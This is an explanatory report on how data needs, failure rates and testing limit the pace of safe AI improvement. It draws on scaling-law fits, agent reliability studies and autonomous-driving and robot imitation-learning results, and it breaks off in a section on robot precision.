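# How much data, how many failed changes and how much testing each AI improvement takes

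## What has to be measured to say how fast AI can safely improve?

Developers improve an artificial intelligence (AI) system by repeatedly replacing it with a new version. This is true of language models, which write text and code; AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools; and robots and self-driving cars. Developers need data to build each new version, some attempts turn out worse than the version already in use, and someone has to test the result before anyone can rely on it. How fast AI can safely improve depends on how much data, how many failed attempts and how much testing each improvement takes.

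The question comes from software reliability engineering, which estimates how often programs fail, and from self-driving cars, where a software update can kill someone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies methods from software reliability engineering to AI. According to the paper, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. That evidence applies to one configuration and may no longer hold once the model, its data or its tools change.

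A safe pace here means one at which the evidence for each version keeps up with its release. Developers can go faster than that. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) described evaluators under pressure from rapid development and sharply rising computing costs, just as the newest models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

### One increment from start to finish

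An increment is one step of improvement, from a working version of a system to the next accepted version. It starts with data, which can be examples of the behaviour the team wants or records of situations that the current version handled badly. The team then produces a candidate by training the model further or changing something around it, such as its instructions or tools. The team compares the candidate with the old version to find gains and regressions, which are things the old version did well and the candidate does worse. It also tests for critical failures, which are serious enough that the team should withdraw the version or never release it. The team then accepts the candidate, repairs and retests it, or discards it.

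Real procedures follow roughly this order. OpenAI tests each candidate language model on sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat, and its own experts also use the model before launch to catch problems that the automatic tests miss. For driverless taxis, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the driving and finds what to improve. The decision to accept a change comes after this testing. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) requires the same kind of analysis for a safety-relevant software update as for the first release, with twelve acceptance criteria.

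The time from starting work on an increment to accepting the version that contains it is the release cycle. Three quantities set its length: the data each increment needs, the share of changes that fail, and the number of tests behind each accepted version. A simple formula shows how they interact. Suppose gathering data takes time D, building the candidate takes B and testing takes T, and suppose a share f of candidates fail and send the team back to the start. The average number of attempts is then 1/(1 − f), and the average release cycle is

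(D + B + T) / (1 − f).

If each candidate takes four weeks of data collection, two of training and two of testing, and half of all candidates fail, an accepted version takes 16 weeks on average. Halving the training time reduces that only to 14 weeks. The formula is crude, because repairing a failed candidate rarely means starting over and teams work on several candidates at once, but it shows why faster training alone may not speed up improvement much.

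People disagree about which of these terms will dominate. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits the pace, because systems have to learn the unusual cases that arise in real tasks inside organisations, and few people want to be test subjects where errors have serious consequences. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks what happens if skills transfer well from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect. Narayanan concedes that such transfer would be strong evidence against a speed limit. The disagreement is therefore empirical, and it concerns D and T much more than B.

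### Average performance and reliability

Most published scores for AI systems are averages that give the share of test tasks a system gets right. They don't measure whether the system would succeed on the same task again, or how bad its failures are.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They repeated every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail on purpose. One of their measures averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but a user could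 learn which tasks to give the first agent and couldn't predict when the second would succeed. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks.

Failures also differ in severity. A badly formatted answer and a deleted customer database both count as one failed task, but only the deletion is a critical failure. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score. It also matters whether a person can catch errors before they take effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it works alone.

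### Failure rates and nines

A failure rate is the probability of failure per unit of use. The unit may be a request, a task, a mile or an hour, and Pan and colleagues add the tool call, which is a single use of a piece of software by an agent. Calculating the rate requires a count of use, because ten reported accidents could come from a thousand hours of operation or from a billion.

Engineers often express reliability in nines. A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines of reliability per flight hour.

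A reliability figure in nines means little without its unit. One failure per million miles is six nines per mile, but for a car that averages 30 miles an hour it is one failure in about 33,000 hours, or between four and five nines per hour. The frequency of failures also depends on volume. At three nines per request, a person who sends 20 requests a day sees a failure about every 50 days, while a company that handles 100 million requests a day has about 100,000 failures daily.

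VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's rule of thumb for improving reliability, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." If he is right, going from 90% to 99% takes about as much effort as going from 99.99% to 99.999%, although users would hardly notice the second improvement in an ordinary demonstration. This is a practitioner's impression and isn't based on measurement.

### From one step to a whole task

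Agents and robots work in long chains of steps, so a low failure rate per step can produce a high failure rate per task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error makes the task fail, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
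| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes about 37% of its 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it needs to succeed at 99.99% of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length. If a system succeeds at each step with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This gain of less than one percentage point is hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

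The steps in a real task are seldom independent. One error may make others more likely, and the true success rate is then lower than the early steps suggest. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running total. They planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the more new ones the model made at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Models that reason at length before answering, which are now common, were largely unaffected.

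*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a similar decline in nine models, all small or fairly old. Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, but the plain p-to-the-n curve still fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. A good fit to that curve is therefore weak evidence that the risk per step stays constant.

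Dependence between steps can also help. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or failures may be concentrated in a few tasks. If 1% of steps fail in a set of 100-step tasks, 37% of tasks succeed when the failures are independent, but 99% succeed when all the failures fall in 1% of the tasks. Shared failures do harm when one component is supposed to check another. Two reviewers who each miss 1% of errors will both miss one in 10,000 if they are independent, and one in 100 if they have the same blind spots. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail.

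Researchers still disagree about which effect is stronger over a long task. The argument rests on data from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete with 50% success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of that human time. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, and the task length for 99% success would be about 1/70 of the length for 50%. The length for 80% success would be about a third of the 50% length, but METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it was between a sixth and a quarter. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that lets the risk change, and found that it fell as tasks went on, for every model and for humans. Ord was persuaded and gave up the constant rate in *Hazard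 Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

This decline may be an illusion. Suppose half the tasks in a set carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and half carry a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, although no single task has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot be used to separate this sorting from a real decline, so it also uses repeated runs of the same task. If tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that succeeds at one once will usually succeed again. If they differ little, one success makes a second little more likely. How often runs agree therefore helps show how much sorting has occurred. On this analysis no model shows a clear decline, and for five leading models in the older of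 METR's two data releases the risk seems to rise. In the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which cannot be tested with these data.

Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on the task length for 99% success. Performance at the 50% success level is therefore a poor guide to performance at 99% or higher, and developers who need that reliability have to measure it directly.

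### Human driving as a yardstick

Driving gives the most familiar standard for a low rate of critical failure. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that traffic crashes killed 36,640 people in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). The national estimate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 (Fox 32 Chicago, *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, 2026). Rounded to one death per 100 million miles, this is a reliability of eight nines per mile, or 99.999999%.

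*Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. That gives one death per 10 billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. The very good deep-learning models it uses as examples reach three to five nines. Much of this gap comes from the choice of what to count. Readers objected that few of those 100 decisions are matters of life and death, and that a driver can correct most wrong ones with the next decision.

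Drivers look much less reliable when measured by errors instead of deaths. The American Automobile Association's *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers* (1965) recorded 143,695 errors, one for every 0.4 mile of travel. At 100 decisions per mile, that is an error in 2.5% of decisions, which is short of two nines (99% correct). Drivers survive their mistakes because there is usually room to recover and because other drivers compensate. *Human Factors*, a chapter on road safety, cites a study of urban intersections that found about 2,000 near misses for every crash. Some of the ten nines are therefore due to road engineers, car designers and everyone else on the road.

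A language model's error rate per answer is much more like the 1965 count than the death rate, so comparing it with the death rate exaggerates the human lead. Self-driving cars and human drivers can be compared by deaths per mile, though showing that a car matches the human rate takes a very large number of miles. Language models have no such common unit, because one request may be for a spelling and the next may give an agent permission to delete files. A model's failure rate is therefore meaningful only alongside a statement of what counted as a use and what counted as a failure.

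## How much data does the next improvement of a language model take?

Developers build most of a language model's ability by training it to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Loss falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. A scaling law is a formula that fits this curve, and it can be used to estimate how much data a given improvement takes.

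### The data multiplier

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022 together with a model named Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text that the model hasn't seen, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error that comes from a model too small to hold all the patterns in the text. B/D^β, the data term, is the error that comes from too little text. The constants A and B set the size of these two errors, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

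To divide the data term by k, a team needs a new amount of data D′ such that B/D′^β = B/(k·D^β). Solving for D′ gives the data multiplier:

D′ = k^(1/β) · D

Hoffmann and colleagues reported β as 0.28. At that value, cutting the data term by 10% takes about 1.46 times as much data. Halving the term takes about 12 times as much, and halving it twice takes about 140 times as much.

Those figures are out of date because the fit contained an error. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the coloured points of a published chart, fitted the same formula again and got β = 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original software had stopped searching for the best fit too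 early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 distorted the printed formula further.

The exponent varies with the text and the training settings. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on filtered web text. They got an exponent of 0.43 with a standard setting for weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, and 0.53 with a setting ten times stronger. The table applies the multiplier to each fit.

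| Fit | β | Data for a 10% cut | Data for a halving | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as printed in 2022 | 0.28 | 1.46× | 12× | 3,700× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 1.33× | 6.7× | 540× |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 0.427 | 1.28× | 5.1× | 220× |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 0.525 | 1.22× | 3.7× | 80× |

The choice of fit hardly matters for a small step but matters a lot for a large one. Even within the 2024 fit, moving one standard error either way gives a multiplier between 1.31 and 1.36 for a 10% cut, but between about 390 and 780 for a tenfold cut. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that forecasts generally become less certain the further they are from the sizes researchers have tested.

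A fit with a higher exponent can still predict a smaller gain from more data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Both versions of the fit put its loss between 1.9 and 2.0, but the corrected one has a higher floor and a smaller data term, about 0.075 compared with 0.14 in the original. Doubling the data would therefore lower the loss by about 0.017 in the corrected fit and 0.025 in the original. Halving the data term takes less data in the corrected fit, but it also lowers the loss by less. It would take 6.7 times the data and bring the total loss from 1.97 to 1.94, a reduction of less than 2%.

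### When fresh text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes every training token is new. Good text is scarce, so developers often train on the same text several times, but a model trained on a passage too many times starts to memorise it instead of learning from it.

Lovelace and colleagues measured how much this costs. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes over the text. Then they compared the loss of each model with the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for the same number of fresh tokens. The simplest version of their law adds the difference as a penalty:

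L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and P is a constant that measures how badly repetition hurts. Repeated text still counts as data in the third term, but the penalty grows with every pass. It is larger for big models and for small datasets. In a more flexible version the penalty grows faster than the number of passes, roughly as R^1.7. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, their fitted values for that version give the following:

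| Passes over the text | Data term | Repetition penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Eight passes over the same text give about five-sixths of the benefit of eight times as much fresh text, and they halve the error due to limited data. Repetition alone cannot halve that error again in this example, because the sum is lowest near eight passes and then rises.

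An older law for repeated data, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), assumes that the value of repetition falls towards zero but never becomes negative. On the runs with repeated data, it explained 58% of the variation in loss, while the simplest penalty formula explained 95%. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, the best choice is 700 million parameters and ten passes under the Chinchilla formula, but 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the new law. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and compared their perplexity, which is e^L and can be read as the number of equally likely choices. It was 20.4 for the smaller model and 17.7 for the larger.

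Strong weight decay reduced P from 0.023 to 0.007, so developers can use it to make models somewhat more tolerant of repeated text. However, it raises the loss when the text is fresh. These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the experiments don't show whether the same constants hold at that scale.

### What cleaner data saves

A team that can't find more text can try to improve the text it has. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) adds data quality to the formula by replacing the data term with B/(D^β·Q^γ). Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse, and γ measures how sensitive the loss is to Q.

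The researchers damaged training data on purpose. For language modelling, they used datasets of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, and replaced half the tokens with random ones in between none and half of the samples. For English-to-German translation, they used up to 2 million sentence pairs and blanked out half the tokens in the damaged samples. Each task took 63 training runs, covering three dataset sizes and seven quality levels with three repetitions of each combination. The fits gave β = 0.40 and γ = 0.40 for language modelling, and β = 0.25 and γ = 0.17 for translation.

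The amount of data needed to offset damage depends on the ratio of the two exponents, γ/β, although the paper interprets values of γ below 1 as a sign that models tolerate moderate damage well. When quality falls to Q, keeping the data term constant takes Q^(−γ/β) times as much data. In language modelling the ratio is almost exactly 1, so a dataset with half its samples damaged has to be twice as large, as if the damaged half contributed nothing. In translation it has to be about 1.6 times as large, so damaged sentence pairs are still of some use.

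By the same arithmetic, cleaning a language-modelling dataset in which 10% of samples are corrupt helps about as much as adding 11% more data. That is less than the 33% more data needed to cut the data term by 10% in the corrected Chinchilla fit. But the experiment corrupted text only by scrambling tokens, while real text is more often repetitive, wrong or irrelevant to what users want. Selecting better text may therefore save much more data than the experiment suggests. The experiment also used only one small model per task.

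### Where the exponent comes from

Until recently, β was known only from fits. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive it from two properties of the text. The first is how much context helps predict the next token. Each extra token of context helps less than the one before, and after n tokens the uncertainty that more context could still remove has fallen as n^(−h). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n positions apart, it falls as n^(−c).

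A dataset of D tokens contains random noise of about 1/√D. A link between tokens at distance n can be detected above this noise only if n^(−c) is larger than 1/√D, so the longest context a model can learn from grows as D^(1/(2c)). Substituting that length into the first relation shows that the excess loss falls as D^(−h/(2c)), with no parameters left to fit.

On TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, h is 0.325 and c is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The measured learning curves of small models agreed with both predictions. At these exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and about 140 times as much on WikiText, far more than in the fits to web text.

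The derivation assumes that both quantities follow power laws and that a model quickly learns to use any context whose effect is detectable in the data. The experiments reached contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. If the theory also holds at that scale, a better design of the same general kind would lower the loss without reducing how much more data each further halving takes. The paper leaves open whether a different kind of architecture would have a higher exponent.

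Zhao and Ren offer another explanation, based on rare patterns. A pattern that occurs with probability q in each sample is unlikely to appear until the dataset holds about 1/q samples. As data grows, the model learns rarer and rarer patterns, and the exponent depends on how quickly they become rare and how quickly they stop mattering for the loss. This explanation assumes independent samples and a learner that needs to see each pattern only once. That is too simple for real training, but the explanation is important for reliability because a situation that comes up in one document in a million takes about a million documents to appear once, however much harm a mistake in that situation would do.

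More training data cannot fix some errors. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines the reliability ceiling of a task as I(X;Y)/H(Y). H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. No model can exceed the ceiling, because processing the input cannot add information about the right output. For example, if someone asks for a report "in the usual format" and the model has no record of that format, a larger training set won't help.

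Majumdar divides the shortfall into missing context, which a user or a search tool could supply, and subjective judgement, as in creative writing, where there is no settled answer. A fully specified programming task has a ceiling of 1 if every program that meets the specification counts as correct. The ceiling is a share of information, so a ceiling of 0.9 doesn't mean that a model can succeed 90% of the time.

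The same paper derives a scaling law in which the loss above the floor is the larger of A/N^α and B/D^β instead of their sum. If that is right, a model that is too small gains almost nothing from more data. The derivation rests on the strong assumptions that the patterns shared across tasks follow power laws and that the model learns each pattern as a simpler, well-understood statistical method would. Nobody can observe the ceiling or these patterns directly, and the paper illustrates them with rough proxies. The paper gives a reason why some tasks stop improving, but no number that a developer could use to plan the next version.

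### From lower loss to better task results

Users want completed tasks, and a given reduction in loss does not always add the same number of them. If an answer has 20 tokens that must all be right, and the loss on each token is l, the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−20l). Halving l from 0.4 to 0.2 raises that chance from 0.03% to 2%, a gain that most tests would miss. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the chance from 14% to 37%. Zhao and Ren make the general point that when a test gives no credit for partial success, steady progress in loss can look like a sudden new ability.

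Once most answers are right, the failure rate is close to 20l, so each further nine of reliability requires a tenfold cut in l. If l fell in proportion to the data term, with β = 0.366, each nine would take 540 times as much data as the one before. Karpathy's rule of thumb that each nine takes the same amount of work would then be far too optimistic.

The assumption probably overstates the data needed in some cases and understates it in others. Average loss covers all kinds of text, most of which has no bearing on a particular task, so a team that collects the right examples may need much less data. A rare and dangerous failure may contribute so little to average loss that adding a lot of general data doesn't reduce it. Lovelace and colleagues found that a model with higher loss can still do better on tasks. In one comparison on 500 million unique tokens, the model with strong weight decay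 predicted unseen text slightly worse than the standard one (a perplexity of 18.75 against 18.52) but scored better on a set of 19 language tasks. Studies of robots and self-driving cars avoid this problem by directly measuring how failures change with data.

### Reinforcement learning

After training a model on text, developers improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and agentic tasks comes from this stage, so it would be especially useful to know how much data each gain takes here.

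The largest open study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on it. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems aside and measured the share that the model solved, averaged over 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

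R(C) − R₀ = (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R(C) is the success rate after computation C, R₀ is the starting rate, and R_max is the ceiling that the rate approaches as computation increases. C_mid is the computation that yields half of the gain from R₀ to R_max, and b sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted a curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

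The ceiling is the main difference from the scaling law for text. With b = 1, for example, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much computation as reaching half of it, and reaching 99% takes 11 times as much as reaching 90%. Past that point, only a change of method helps. The best recipe in the study had a ceiling of 0.61. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, one of the improvements in that recipe, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without any new data. Other popular changes mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

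These results don't show how much data an improvement takes, because the team kept the set of problems fixed and used additional computation to make more passes over it. To find out, researchers would have to change the number and variety of problems and measure how R_max changes.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The multipliers so far apply when a team keeps its methods and adds data. Methods improve every year, and an optimist can fairly object that needing 6.7 times the data matters little if better algorithms and better text soon cut the data needed for the same result several-fold.

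Strong evidence shows that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls rapidly each year, but the rate is very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the estimates. Ho's best guess is that the computation needed falls by a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The central estimates of the individual studies range from 3 to about 20. The highest headline figure, 60, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is a subjectively weighted average over capability levels, and the median over the same levels is 16.

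These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Developers often keep their training computation secret, so each trend line is based on a few models. Most estimates assume that all laboratories are equally good at any given time, and dropping that assumption could make one estimate nine times smaller. Little is publicly known about how much computation reinforcement learning uses. The estimates also measure capability by benchmark scores, which developers can raise without improving real use equally.

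The price users pay to run a model at a given benchmark score is also falling, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers, the paper attributes a factor of about 3 per year to better algorithms.

Ho suspects that better data explains much of the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, which would make data quality far more valuable than the experiments with scrambled tokens imply. Developers now heavily filter and rewrite text, and they generate examples for the tasks they care about. They also train small models on the outputs of large ones, which is called distillation. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for an existing capability, but someone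 must first train the larger model, so it is less useful for estimating what the next advance at the frontier will take.

Some of the gain also appears only at large scale. In experiments that Ho discusses, a modern design needed 6 times less computation than an older one in very small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Extending that trend to the size of recent models gives a factor of more than 20,000, but nobody tested the five orders of magnitude in between.

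In the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving both the data term and the model-size term takes 6.7 times the data and 7.3 times the parameters. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises about 49-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows 5 times a year. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency as well, this growth would cover the 49-fold increase in about a year. At the ends of Ho's range for efficiency gains, it would take about eight months or 20 months. These rough estimates are probably too short, because part of the efficiency gain comes from the growth in scale and so is counted twice.

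## How much data does it take to make a robot or a driving system fail less often?

Researchers can count the failures of robots and driving systems, such as a collision, a car that leaves the road or a part that misses its hole. Most studies of how more data affects these failures use imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded human driving or demonstrations of a task.

Developers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model predicts the path a human driver took in a recording, but its predictions never move the car. In a closed-loop test, the model steers a real or simulated car, so each decision changes the situation it faces next. Open-loop tests take few resources and give smooth curves, but only closed-loop tests show whether the car crashes.

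### Prediction error from 16 to 8,192 hours

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is an open-loop study from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model was end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network turned camera images into a planned path. The researchers trained it on ten datasets, doubling in size from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The largest covered more than 400,000 km, and the test drives came from places that weren't in the training data. The main measure was the average distance between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead, which was 0.912 metres when the model was trained on all 8,192 hours.

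The team tried four formulas for how this error y depends on the hours of data x:

| Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| M1: y = βx^c | The error falls towards zero along a power law |
| M2: y = ε∞ + βx^c | The error falls towards a floor, ε∞ |
| M3: y = β(1/x + γ)^c | The error follows a power law at first and levels off in large datasets |
| M4: y − ε∞ = βx^c·(ε₀ − y)^α | As M2, but with an upper limit ε₀ for an untrained model and an adjustable bend |

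They fitted each formula to the six smallest datasets and compared its forecasts with the errors at 1,024 and 2,048 hours of data. M1 did not capture how the curve flattened. M2 and M4 did about equally well, and they chose M2 because it is simpler. M3's forecasts were too optimistic overall but worked best for turns.

Next the team refitted the chosen formulas to all the data up to 2,048 hours and used them to predict how much data it would take to reach error levels already measured with larger datasets. M2 predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours. For turns, M3 predicted 2,789 hours, when the actual figure was also 8,192. Only one forecast overestimated the data needed, predicting 10,000 hours for lane changes.

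The floor explains much of this optimism. M2 had no floor when fitted to the five smallest datasets. The floor was 0.79 metres with six datasets, 0.81 with eight and about 0.85 with all ten. The error curve flattens visibly only at large dataset sizes, so a team that forecasts from small datasets will tend to expect too much improvement.

With all ten datasets in the fit, Naumann and colleagues estimated what further gains would take:

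| Reduction in prediction error | Additional driving data |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

The last figure is 33 times the largest dataset in the study. It is so high because, in the fitted formula, the error at 8,192 hours is already within 7% of the lowest level that more data could achieve. Cutting the error by 5% therefore means removing about three-quarters of the error that more data could remove. The earlier forecasts were mostly too low, so these may also be too low.

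But the floor is specific to this model. When the team replaced the part that processes images with a larger one, the whole model grew from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters and reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than before. For lane changes, it needed 78% less. Two extra cameras made no difference to the overall error, but in a comparison at 512 hours they reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4% to 5%. This gain doesn't show in the overall error because 92% of the data is ordinary lane keeping. An estimate of the hours needed is therefore valid only for one model design and one mix of driving.

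### Why better predictions may not prevent failures

Naumann and colleagues also let their models steer a simulated car in two highway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far it went before leaving the drivable area. This distance grew until the training data reached 256 hours and then stayed at about 1 km, although the prediction error kept falling with up to 32 times as much data. Neither altering the training images nor enlarging the planning network helped. One failure per kilometre is less than one nine (90% reliability) per mile. Because the research model was deliberately simple and drove in only two highway scenarios, these results are weak evidence of where a better system would stop improving.

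Part of the explanation is covariate shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted to the edge. If the model points the car one degree off course, the car moves 1.7 metres sideways over the next 100 metres. The cameras then show the road from an unfamiliar position, so the next prediction is worse and the car drifts further. An open-loop test doesn't detect this because every prediction starts from the human driver's recorded position.

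A driving model makes far more mistakes if it can't recover from them. Suppose it gets one decision in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 decisions. If the first mistake instead leads to a situation in which every later decision is wrong, the average is about 5. For short drives, the average grows in proportion to the number of decisions if the model recovers, and in proportion to the square of that number if it doesn't. More recordings of ordinary driving can make first mistakes rarer, but they add almost no examples of recovery.

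One remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The model drives while developers record the situations it gets into. They then add the correct action for each situation and train the model again. An hour of this data may improve the model far more than another hour of normal driving, because it covers the situations that the model's errors lead to.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller version of the same gap in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained models on 10,000 to 4 million driving demonstrations, with about 30,000 hours of driving in the largest set. Open-loop error fell in proportion to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188, so halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. In 100 closed-loop simulations, navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort scores rose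 quickly at first, then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

Waymo got a more encouraging result. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 55 times as much as NVIDIA's largest dataset. They trained models to predict the movements of several road users together, then adapted them to plan the car's own path and tested them in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car collided, or if it got much further or less far than the human driver had. As the computation used in training increased, the number of failures fell towards a lower limit, following a power law.

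The team increased model size and data together, so this curve doesn't show the effect of data alone. In their fits, the best use of ten times the computation is a model about four times larger, trained on nearly three times as much data. The best driving model was about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving takes more data relative to model size than language does because the data contains so few examples of uncommon kinds of driving.

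They also suggest that earlier studies found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared models of different designs. That can't explain the NVIDIA result, which came from one basic design trained on different amounts of data. A likelier reason is that NVIDIA's model had to interpret a simulator's artificial camera images, while Waymo's received the positions of roads and vehicles directly. Waymo's model also generated 128 possible paths at every step and picked one close to the consensus, and its simulations were much more varied. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, they don't show which difference matters. But together they show that lower prediction error is weak evidence of fewer failures until someone has checked the link for that system.

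### Demonstrations and precision in robots

Factory robots work in much more controlled conditions than cars, which makes it easier to count failures directly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks and varied both the number of demonstrations and the precision required. In the main task, the arm had to put a square peg into a hole that was wider than the peg by a set clearance. At each clearance, the failure rate F followed a power law in the number of demonstrations N:

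F = k·N^a

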